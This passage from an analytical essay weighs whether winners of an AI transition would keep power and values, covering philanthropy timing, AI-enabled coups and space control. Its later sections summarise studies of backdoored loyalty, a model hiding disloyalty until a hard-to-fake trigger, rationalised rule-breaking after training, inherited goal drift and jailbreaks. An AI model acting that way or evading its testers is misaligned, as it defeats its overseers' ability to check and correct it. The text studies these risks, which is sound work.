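MacAskill can't define an investment as anything done for the sake of the distant future, although that would be a more natural rule. He assumes that most of what matters lies in the distant future, so nearly all of a donor's best options would count as investments, and the only possible answer to whether to spend or invest would be to invest.

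Mogensen also doubts that donors can decide what to do by comparing how much good direct spending can do in different periods, because they have to choose between spending now and investing now. Suppose that a pound spent in 1600 did one unit of good and a pound invested did the same, and that today each does ten. A donor today can expect ten units either way, so the tenfold increase in what direct spending achieves is no reason to save.

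This is a serious problem for influentialness as a way of comparing periods. It weakens the dominance claim less, because an effect shows up in the variance of the outcome whether or not it works through later people. Donors can also avoid the problem by comparing what a particular sum would do if they spent it now with what it would do if they kept it.

### Keeping money for a later hinge

The case for saving money is that 200 years of compound returns could multiply it 17,000-fold, but the world economy will probably grow a great deal too. A bidder at an auction of star systems would benefit from having a larger share of the world economy. If returns exceed growth by one percentage point a year, the saver's share rises about sevenfold in 200 years.

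Trammell uses land to illustrate the value of patience. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning a plot outright, so someone who buys the plot and sells such a lease pays only about 10% of the price for the use of the land after the lease ends. This works only if courts still recognise the deed in a hundred years, and they might not if somebody has won the AI transition outright.

*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) examines how a donor should time their spending when the interest rate, the discount rate and the cost of doing good can all change. In the basic version of the model that MacAskill uses, the good a donor does at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish, and how good the opportunities are (MacAskill's "influentialness"). The yearly risk of extinction or lock-in goes into the discount rate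 instead, as do the risks that somebody seizes the money or that its trustees' aims change in an unplanned way (*value drift*).

Suppose a saver's share of the world economy would grow sevenfold by the time of a later hinge, and that a given share would do half as much good then as it would now. Let *q* be the chance that the money can still do any good by then. Saving does 7 × 0.5 × *q*, or 3.5*q*, times as much good as spending now, so saving is better only if *q* is more than 1/3.5, or about 29%.

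Trammell briefly surveyed institutions from the past thousand years that were meant to last and had fairly clear aims. He very tentatively estimated that they lost their money or drifted from their aims at a rate of half a percent a year. Some medieval religious orders, for example, took vows of poverty but had palaces two centuries later. At half a percent a year, a fund has about a 37% chance of lasting 200 years, so on these numbers saving is narrowly better.

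But that rate comes from centuries without an AI transition. If the transition adds a separate chance of more than about 22% that the fund will have no say, *q* falls below 29% and the donor should spend now. Someone who accepts the dominance claim will usually put that chance well above 22%, and so has little reason to save for the conference.

However, if the winners of the transition respect existing property, money could be one of the few ways for an outsider to gain influence. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people can sell their claims on space, so a charitable fund that was already rich when AGI arrived might buy a permanent share of the galaxies. The dominance claim would then be a reason to save until AGI arrives, but it would be a reason to spend early if the winners were likely to ignore or confiscate outsiders' wealth.

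The result also depends on the other assumptions. Uncertainty about the ordinary loss rate favours saving, because the fund would probably last if the rate turned out to be low. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 1% a year, the chance of lasting 200 years is about 57% rather than 37%. Diminishing returns favour spending, because a very large fund might use up the best opportunities. If the good it did grew only with the square root of what it spent, seven times the share would do about 2.6 times as much good, and *q* would have to be above 76%.

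The "half" in the calculation has to be an average over what the later hinge might be like. In one of MacAskill's examples, a later person has a 10% chance of finding an option twice as good as today's best and a 90% chance of finding one half as good. The average is 0.65, so the donor should spend the money now if waiting doesn't make it grow. If waiting made the donor's share seven times as large, saving would be better if *q* were above 22%.

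Trammell thinks savers would receive some compensation for the risk of lock-in. If everyone expected a fight over the constitution of a world government, many people would borrow money to hire lobbyists, and interest rates would rise. Higher rates would help a saver only if investors saw the pivotal period coming and money was what counted when it arrived. Trammell doubts that money could have done much about the Cuban Missile Crisis, which depended on presidents and other world leaders.

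In 2020 he thought that spending now would beat saving for the distant future only if this century were the most important of roughly the next ten, and he wasn't convinced that it was. He also pointed out that a donor who expects an important century still has to ask which part of it matters. If the critical year were 2057, someone with money in 2020 should probably have invested it until then.

### Saving until the transition

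On 30 July 2026 Forethought released a conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson on whether large donors should save for the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that could follow once AI does most AI research. The talk was informal and the research was at an early stage. According to Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they mainly argued that a philanthropist who takes advanced AI seriously should expect very high returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original investment, because markets don't seem to have priced in advanced AI. They also argued that donors shouldn't treat AGI as a deadline and should spend most of the money during the explosion.

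The case rested on more than higher returns. Charities struggle to grow quickly because they have to recruit people, and AI that could fully replace human workers would remove that obstacle. Donors could use AI systems to research biodefence, computer security and neglected subjects such as population ethics. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might also, for a while, find exceptionally cost-effective ways to give.

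Davidson and MacAskill also discussed the risks of waiting to give. New donors might crowd out those who had waited, and a rush of spending could attract grifters. A donor could guard against value drift by irrevocably handing the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. They thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors. MacAskill worried that people may be able to learn to give well on a large scale only by trying things in the real world, one after another, a process that no amount of AI thinking can speed up.

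MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Manifund, which funds charitable projects, argues that the share should be more like 30–50%.

Its best argument is that the other donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own AI shares. Suppose you could give away $1 billion this year and supply half of all the funding for the work you care about. People with stakes in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are expected to give $100 billion a year, and if you waited until your money had grown tenfold, their giving would have grown tenfold too, to $1 trillion a year. Your $10 billion would then be about 1% of the funding. If your impact depended on your share of the funding, waiting would make sense only if a given share did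 at least 50 times as much good later.

Some of the other donors would support the same projects as you rather than compete with you. That would help the projects, but it would also mean that your money was needed most before theirs arrived. Either way, waiting looks less attractive than it would if you considered only the returns.

The same problem affects anyone saving for a conference on the stars. The sevenfold gain in the earlier calculation came from wealth growing faster than the world economy. After an AI transition, the other bidders would probably be the people who had owned the AI, and their wealth might have grown much faster than the saver's.

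Manifund also argues that if donors wait until AI can run a foundation, people may already have lost much of their influence. New organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, so some have to start now. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best use of money today may often be whatever will let donors give more, better and faster at the crucial time.

His idea of lock-in escape velocity is another reason not to wait too long, since a group might take power permanently before the intelligence explosion had gone far enough for the saved money to be useful. How much this should worry a donor depends on whether everyone else's money is growing too. If the donor's investments grow tenfold and each dollar does as much good later as it does now, waiting is better as long as the money has more than a 10% chance of arriving in time. If everyone else's money also grows tenfold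 and only the donor's share matters, the donor gains nothing by waiting, so even a small chance of arriving too late is a reason to give now.

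## Whether power won in the transition lasts

A group that took power during the AI transition could still lose it before anyone divided up the stars. The winners would make the later decisions only if the transition concentrated power and that concentration lasted. If each had a 50% chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. They probably aren't independent, since an army of loyal machines would help a group both seize and hold a country.

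### How one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the others just by growing faster, without attacking anyone. Under ordinary growth it couldn't, because the ratio between economies stays the same when they grow at the same rate. If American output is eight times British output and both economies double every 30 years, the ratio will still be eight in a century.

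AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into workers. Extra output would pay for more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output again. Davidson models this with a growth rate that rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so that output at time *t* is

Y(*t*) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*)

where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose two isolated economies start at sizes 2 and 1. By the time the smaller has grown by half, the larger has tripled, and the ratio between them has gone from 2 to 4. By the time the smaller has grown by 90%, the ratio is 20. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, so real economies would have to leave the curve at some point, but the gap could be enormous by then. Davidson mentions that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much.

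Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with one another grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with the other countries, they could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the bloc, the United States would have to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks it could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

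No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. American chipmakers, for example, would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But if losing trade cut every country's output to a third, the United States would keep its share of world output, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in under two years.

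Davidson takes copying more seriously. Followers can often skip the hard work of inventing a technology, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power per problem, and the graph alone made similar systems easier to reproduce. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI might design a new robot, but German workers would probably build it in a German plant, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany.

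To stop this, the American government would have to ban its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks this could happen if a small group had staged a coup and wanted to dominate the world, or if the United States and its allies extended their current controls on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind. Secrets might also become easier to keep, because a company whose researchers were all AI systems would have few employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

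A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world also sets a precedent that could be used against its own members. Suppose 100 people own equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc that leaves the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a government can stop its own citizens from splitting off, and that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together. The first reply works for a single country, but a coalition of countries has no government over it, so it would have to rely on ideology or on promises that AI could enforce.

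Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to manage it, though he calls the idea "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's productive physical capital, which totals about $400 trillion. If it bought $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally estimated that machinery would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would take nearly nine years to grow to $400 trillion, and rivals would probably have caught up. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances because the AI it had by then might be well beyond AGI.

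### Ruling without supporters

A group could instead take over the leading country from inside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a few people, or even one, to do this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later used. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves. With enough loyal AI, a group could manage without the soldiers and clerks who, in an ordinary coup, can refuse to fire or to pass on orders.

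*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) finds that elites have likewise depended on other people throughout economic history. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some of their wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and their factories. They also had good reason to pay for schools and hospitals, since they needed capable workers. Feudal lords relied on others to grow their food, and on stewards, clerks and blacksmiths to run their estates. Someone who owned enough AI and robots might not need any of these people.

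Such an owner would also be hard to tax. In Carvalho's example, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profits on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. The state collects tax at nearly every step. If the family converts the factory to make robots, and the robots cook, garden and farm the family's land, there are no sales or wages left to tax. Governments would then struggle to pay a basic income to people who had lost their jobs, and the rich would have less reason to support one.

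Carvalho presents this as a worst case. The evidence for one part of it is already fairly good. Economists have found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest.

AI might also become so cheap that anyone could run AGI at home. Carvalho thought this had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. If it happened, every country could have its own systems, and no AI company could threaten a country by cutting off its access. But cheap AI would make workers just as replaceable as expensive AI would. Competition between AI companies may therefore do much more to protect countries from one another than to protect citizens from their rulers.

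Rulers don't always act from self-interest, though. Toby Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that an economist watching the debates over women's suffrage in England might well have asked why men would ever share their power. Ord thinks a key part of the answer is that it was the right thing to do. His example qualifies Carvalho's account, in which elites keep democratic institutions mainly because they need workers. It is less reassuring about a small group that has just staged a coup, because its members have already shown that they are unwilling to share power.

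### Losing influence without a seizure

People could also lose control of the future without a coup or an AI system trying to take over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. Shops sell the coffee people like because people have money, and people have money mainly because someone wants their work. If nobody wanted their work, producers would have less reason to care what they like.

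Each step towards this could be sensible for whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to a faster competitor that lets AI decide. Students stop training for work they expect AI to do, which gives employers even more reason to automate it. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Companies that grow rich this way can spend money on changing laws and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

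People could lose influence over the economy without becoming poor, if their incomes keep rising while they decide a smaller and smaller part of what the economy does. In a harsher scenario, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

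This would support the dominance claim in an odd way. The AI transition would settle that people don't make the later decisions, but there might be no winner who had planned what happened instead. The AI systems and companies left in charge could keep competing and changing for a very long time.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They show a society moving towards disaster with little resistance, although people have usually fought over technologies that threatened them. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Beliefs about AI could also cause upheaval before the technology does, much as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a *social singularity*.

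This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power quietly, but a weaker reason to think they would keep it. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that companies with growing economic power could overcome attempts to protect people through politics or culture. Much also depends on timing, because a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs workers. A protest movement that formed before most jobs were automated would have much more bargaining power than one that formed afterwards, so Jedlička's argument is strongest if people become alarmed early.

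### How much a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast everyone is moving. Suppose one AI company is four months ahead of a rival, and AI then starts helping with its research and doubles its pace of progress. If the rival goes through the same acceleration four months later, the lead grows to eight months of progress at the old pace. If both companies speed up at the same time, the gap in capability stays the same, but the rival needs only two months to reach the leader's current level.

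Ord doubts that AI research will speed up without limit. He told Wiblin that it could if progress comes mainly from making small changes and keeping whatever works, but that nobody knows whether it does. He also thinks that a superintelligence fresh from a data centre would resemble a brilliant graduate with no work experience. It might need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job, because some lessons come only from living through events. That delay would give rivals time to catch up.

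Even if AI doubled the pace of research, its capabilities would grow far more slowly than the weekly doublings that would make a three-month lead overwhelming. Ord is very uncertain about the timing. He gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world and was at least doubling the pace of science, but said he couldn't rule out its arriving within nine months.

A close race between companies doesn't necessarily mean a close race between countries. For example, two American companies could stay level with each other while the United States pulled far ahead of every other country.

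### What has ended regimes before

The historical record gives little reason to think that anyone can rule forever. The Qin dynasty, whose minister Li Si saw a chance that came once in 10,000 ages, lasted about 15 years after it unified China. That is not much longer than Hitler's Reich lasted, and the Soviet Union lasted 69 years. These are famous failures, so their average would not show how long a typical regime lasts. Trammell's rough estimate for institutions that were meant to endure is a slower loss rate of half a percent a year, but half of them would still be gone in about 140 years.

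*AGI and Lock-in* traces past instability to foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies that favour new values, and revolt. The question is which of these would still threaten the winners of an AI transition.

A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. No such government has ever existed, but *AGI and Lock-in* regards this as weak evidence about the future, because until recently nobody had the technology to run one. If two or more great powers remained, they could still go to war. Ord argues that if the United States came close to being able to neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong incentive to strike first. A country might therefore be in most danger just before its lead became decisive.

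Death would limit a ruler's power less if he could avoid it. Forethought's essay on path-dependence gives the hypothetical example of Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A ruler who expected to live for a thousand years would also have a strong selfish reason to make his regime last that long, which a ruler who expects to die at 80 lacks.

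How much difference this would make is disputed. Caplan thinks succession drove ideological change in communist states, while Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. They could both be right, because Caplan is describing regimes' ideology and Sandberg how long individuals held power. A regime's goals can change when a dictator dies, even if the regime survives, but a coup may change little besides who rules. The dominance claim requires values to last as well as rulers, so Caplan's point is at least as relevant to it as Sandberg's estimate.

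Sandberg's estimate also assumes that the other dangers to a dictator stay the same. Ending ageing would lengthen a reign much more if the risk of overthrow also fell. Suppose that a dictator has an 8% chance each year of being overthrown by a coup, revolt or invasion, and a 4% chance of dying or becoming too ill to rule. (These rates are invented, but they roughly reproduce Sandberg's result.) The average reign is then 1/0.12, or about 8 years. Without ageing it is 1/0.08, or 12.5 years, about four years longer. Now suppose that loyal AI cuts the risk of overthrow to 0.8% a year. The average reign is then about 21 years with ageing and 125 years without it, so ending ageing adds more than a century.

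Even a ruler who died might still choose what the next generation wanted. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems that somebody has designed, and thinks people will probably be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator could then have a population that sincerely approved of the regime and needed no surveillance. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents in a democracy could unintentionally stop it by making sure that their children shared their values.

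New technology would stop destabilizing regimes at *technological maturity*, when nothing major was left to invent. Until then, AI would speed up invention, so the first rulers after AGI might face more shocks in a decade than earlier rulers faced in a century. They would have far better forecasts and advice than earlier rulers, but any remaining rivals would have them too.

AI forces could end successful revolts if they stayed loyal and vastly outnumbered everyone else's. The incumbents could then lose power only through their own actions. A winning coalition could split, as the bloc of 51 might, and each half could have its own robots. A dictator could also decide to give up power, though MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are also more likely than most to be narcissists or sadists.

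Most of the old causes of change could disappear, but mainly for a power that had already beaten its rivals and could rely on its machines. If several powers remain, war and fast-moving technology would still be dangerous, and the record of past regimes is a better guide to whether power lasts.

### Lock-in escape velocity

If rulers can use each safe period to secure a longer one, they reach "lock-in escape velocity" and don't have to remove every danger at once. Their chance of lasting forever depends on how quickly their risk of losing power falls.

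If a government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, its chance of surviving ten periods is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and it will almost certainly fall in the end. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 10% and halves each period. The chance of never losing power is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

About half of the total danger comes in the first period, and after the first few there is hardly any left.

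A government has a chance of lasting forever only if its risks of falling in each future period add up to a finite total. The risk can shrink towards zero without meeting this condition. If it is 10% in the first period, half of 10% in the second, a third of 10% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit, and the government is certain to fall eventually.

| Risk of losing power in each period | Still in power after 10 periods | After 100 | After 1,000 |
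|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 59% | 47% |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A government also won't last forever if it faces a small risk that never goes away. If the risk halves each period until it reaches 0.1% and then stays there, the government has about a 74% chance of surviving 100 periods but only a 30% chance of surviving 1,000. Coups within the ruling group or attacks that nobody has thought of might pose such a risk.

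But a government may not need to hold power permanently to shape the later future. In MacAskill's example, the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, so ten periods last 10,230 years and twenty last more than ten million. Even if the risk of losing power stayed at 10% a period, the government would have about a 12% chance of lasting through all twenty. A conference on the stars forty years after AGI would fall within the third period. At that risk, the government would have at least a 73% chance of still being in power for it, even without having reached escape velocity.

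*AGI and Lock-in* gives several reasons why the risk might fall over time. A dominant group could at first spend only enough to stay stable for a few decades, then spend more on stability as it grew richer. It could learn from experience how to build more reliable AI. It could also put off deciding what to do with its power. Members who would never agree to fix a set of values permanently might agree to keep the peace for thirty years, and become surer of their values over the following centuries.

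The last of these reasons counts both for and against the dominance claim. A society could become almost impossible to overthrow long before its members had decided what to do with the stars. If they were still debating this, the transition would have determined who took part in the debate, but perhaps not its outcome.

MacAskill's example has a weak point: it assumes that a ruler can use each safe period to secure a longer one. Many past rulers used their quiet years to crush opponents and build up their police, and their regimes fell anyway. Something has to make the next ruler's efforts build on each other when theirs did not. MacAskill suggests the ability to preserve loyal minds and the disappearance of outside rivals, so escape velocity is a way of reaching those conditions in stages, not a substitute for them.

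### Holding on to the stars

A technological lead tends to fade, because the leader eventually runs out of things to invent and everyone else catches up. Davidson points out that a lead in resources needn't fade. Suppose the United States has 90% of world output and takes 90% of the Sun's energy. Even after other countries build equally good machines, it will still have nine times as much energy to run its machines as all of them combined have to run theirs.

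It is less clear whether a country could take a share of space much larger than its share of world output. If the United States had 60% of output and tried to take nearly the whole solar system, the rest of the world would have strong reasons to stop it. But going first may have advantages. On 10 November 2026 Forethought released a conversation in which Davidson and Avi Parrack, who had worked there on space governance, discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. An early lead would give a country the best orbits, more practice, and factories in space that no longer needed supplies from Earth.

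Davidson and Parrack also discussed whether the United States could use the lead to keep its rivals out of space, and how those rivals could fight back by jamming signals, hacking, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to hit, so a determined attack might end even a 99% share of launches. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but to hold back from using it.

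Other star systems are different because they are so far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that they are much easier to defend than to capture, and their argument makes permanent ownership plausible. If defenders keep that advantage, the first division of the galaxy could last without anyone ruling all of it, because even a fairly weak owner could hold what it has.

Defence has had the advantage before and then lost it. Castles protected their owners until attackers learned to break them, and trenches stopped armies only for a while. Ownership of the stars would be permanent only if defence stayed easier than attack through every invention up to technological maturity. Two powers that divided the galaxy just after AGI would be relying on a guess about weapons nobody had yet designed.

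The first probe to leave might also not be the first to arrive. If one group sends a probe at 99% of the speed of light to a star 50,000 light-years away, and a rival later sends one at 99.9%, the faster probe arrives first even if it leaves 450 years later, ignoring the time needed to speed up and slow down. For a star ten light-years away, it would have to leave within about 33 days of the first. An early start could therefore decide who gets the nearby stars, but most of the galaxy would stay open to latecomers with slightly faster probes, unless an agreement stopped them from launching.

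Aliens might one day dispute the owners' claims, but in the very long run permanent control becomes more likely again. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years, space will have expanded so much that travellers can reach only the nearest few dozen galaxies. A single institution that controlled such a group of galaxies by then would never again face an outside rival.

The owner's own colonies could be a more serious threat. The probes in MacAskill's essay would carry an AGI and set up radio telescopes to receive further instructions. A colony 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for Earth to answer a question, and a fleet sent to restore order would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. If star systems are easy to defend, a colony that stopped obeying could defend itself against its owner as easily as against anyone else. An owner on Earth would therefore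 keep the colony only as long as the AI systems there still shared its goals.

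## Whether AI systems keep the values they are given

Even at home, the winners of the AI transition would depend on AI systems that kept learning for centuries and helped to build their own replacements. The winners might choose the values of the first systems and find that later ones had different values. Distant colonies are an extreme case of the same problem.

### Why learning could change a mind's values

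Error correction doesn't stop a mind from changing its views when it learns something new. How serious this is depends on how the mind works. If an AI had its goals in a separate component, such as a formula that scored outcomes, it could learn anything about the world without changing them, and preserving its values would take little more than storing that component accurately. People don't seem to work like that. *AGI and Lock-in* describes human values as a mixture of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, all of which experience can alter. Someone who spends a year working in a prison may end up with different views on punishment, and it would be hard to separate what they learned from the change in their values.

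Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, resemble people in having no separate list of goals that developers could protect from change. This is because training adjusts the same billions of numbers for everything a model knows and does.

Goals also depend on concepts, which can shift. For example, an AI that must give every citizen a vote may one day have to decide whether a thousand copies of one mind count as one citizen or a thousand.

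Some causes of value change in people may not apply to AI. Human values shift with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such shifts helped our ancestors reproduce. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could build AI without most of these shifts. Learning could still change an AI's values, and developers couldn't remove it because an AI that never learned anything would soon be useless.

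### The remedies and what they cost

*AGI and Lock-in* considers how an institution could stay stable even if individual AI systems drift. For important or unclear decisions, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original system. The copy would not have drifted, but it would know nothing about the intervening centuries. It might have to learn a lot before it could judge, and its verdict could depend on who briefed it and in what order. The institution could therefore brief several copies differently, let some advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer. If they still disagreed because they had heard the same arguments in a different order, that would be a warning sign.

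The institution could also show a fresh copy an honest summary of what the experienced systems now wanted. If the copy was sure that those systems had broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution would treat this as drift. But this test can't easily tell corruption from moral progress. A well-educated European of 1600 would have been appalled by an honest summary of what most people now think about religion and the position of women. The report accepts that its methods would also block changes that come from reflection.

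Retesting is slower and more expensive. Testers could put a system through simulated crises to see whether it stayed loyal. If a system had to spend years on a research problem, copies of it that spent much less time on the problem could supervise it, and every new design would need their approval. The testers would need to be at least as capable as the system, or it might spot a flaw in the simulation that they had missed. An institution that wanted better AI would therefore have to improve it in small steps, perhaps with several testers for each stronger system.

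A disloyal system might also wait for a signal that testers couldn't fake. For example, it could behave well until somebody showed it the prime factors of a particular huge number, which can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check. To catch this, testers would have to read the system's intentions from its internal workings. According to the report, it is more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AI transparent enough for this. But material that had changed a system's mind might also persuade the testers who studied it.

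Majority votes among copies with different histories work well against random drift. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of going wrong, a vote of 11 copies goes wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if a misleading argument persuades 60% of the copies that hear it, voting makes errors more likely. A single copy goes wrong 60% of the time, a vote of 11 about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%.

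An institution that was very afraid of drift could stop its systems from considering such an argument at all. It could use simple AI to recognise the argument and filter it out, and accept a safe but worse answer to any question that required considering it. At the extreme, it could stop all work in philosophy, and then all technological change. This might keep its values fixed for a very long time, but if it stopped technological change before it was able to leave the Earth, it would not outlast the planet.

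Some of these methods would be cruel if the AI systems could suffer. Repeatedly wiping a person's memory and putting them through staged emergencies would be seriously wrong, and nobody knows whether doing the same to an AI would be too. This concern might deter a decent institution more than a ruthless one.

*AGI and Lock-in* is less confident about AI systems keeping their values than about storing information or fending off rivals. Engineers can list the ways a disk fails and calculate how many copies they need, but nobody has a complete list of the experiences that could change a mind. The report's only example of general intelligence was humans, who often change their values.

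### What further training does

Some early evidence comes from language models. Developers usually turn a raw model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, then training it on pairs of answers so that it learns to produce the kind people prefer. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four small models through this process, repeatedly asking them 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

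Fine-tuning set the models' values early. When one model trained on real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. The same model became 15 points more supportive of immigration when it trained on made-up tasks instead. Later training on preferences usually changed the models' values less, though one method still moved answers on climate change 27 points towards support. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. When they made pairs that differed in values, the training could reshape the model's views. So the earlier values seem to have lasted largely because the standard preference data contained little that would change them.

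In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model to act against values it had already been given. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, to follow a constitution of five rules, including one against causing harm. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain behaviour, to teach it to answer harmful requests that they had rewritten as maths problems.

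The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests before training and 82% after 60 training steps. The models with a constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps and had almost caught up after 120. When the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some other prompts, the figure after 120 steps was still 65%. A model that had never learned the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule itself didn't slow the change.

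In 92% of the harmful answers from constitution-trained models, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%. Showing the models the constitution again didn't restore their refusals, so they hadn't simply forgotten their rules. This is a problem for anyone relying on an AI to enforce a constitution, because the AI's interpretation can change even if the text stays the same.

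Other experiments are more encouraging. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The model beat one given the same amount of training, all of the usual kind, on 44 of 53 tests, and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. When the researchers then trained both models to give false or unsafe medical answers, the model trained on those conversations got worse by less.

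Teaching values early in training may also help them last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning but left behaviour from initial training much more intact. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned their values from the start of training and were then trained on 60,000 chemistry examples. Their values weakened but remained stronger than those of models that had learned values later.

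The early start didn't protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Jailbreaks worked about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and between 20% and 60% of the time afterwards, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples, one for every 20 chemistry examples, brought the rate back to about 2%. So a model's values may not survive further training on their own, but a developer can sometimes preserve them by adding a small amount of safety data. This fits the dominance claim fairly well, provided the winners of the transition keep control of the training and still want the same things.

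### Long use and handing over to a successor

A model can also drift from its assigned goal during a long task, without any new training. *Technical Report* (Arike et al., 2025) found some drift in every AI agent it tested, in tasks that could run to more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

Newer models keep to their assigned goals better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction, and some went further. Only GPT-5.1 consistently held to its goal across all versions of the test. A new system can apparently pick up its predecessor's drift just by reading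 the predecessor's records, which is a problem for an institution that needs to brief new copies.

Conversation can also move a model away from its usual manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) simulated 100 conversations in each of several fields and found that a model drifted from its normal assistant character during therapy and philosophical talk about AI, but hardly at all during coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in much longer coding sessions and did find drift. Compressing the session's history didn't reliably undo it, but a single short reminder largely did. Reminders failed in the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, probably because training had changed the model's underlying numbers, which a conversation doesn't do. Going back to a stored copy would undo either kind of drift, but the model would lose whatever it had learned since.

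Small changes in values could add up over many generations of AI systems. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that a model can gradually lose its safety behaviour when it is repeatedly trained on its own harmless outputs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that when an AI system changes how it improves itself, earlier guarantees about its goals need checking again, and that existing proofs cover only idealised agents. If a value had a 99% chance of surviving each handover from one system to the next, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 handovers. An institution could limit this loss by comparing each new system with the stored original instead of its immediate predecessor.

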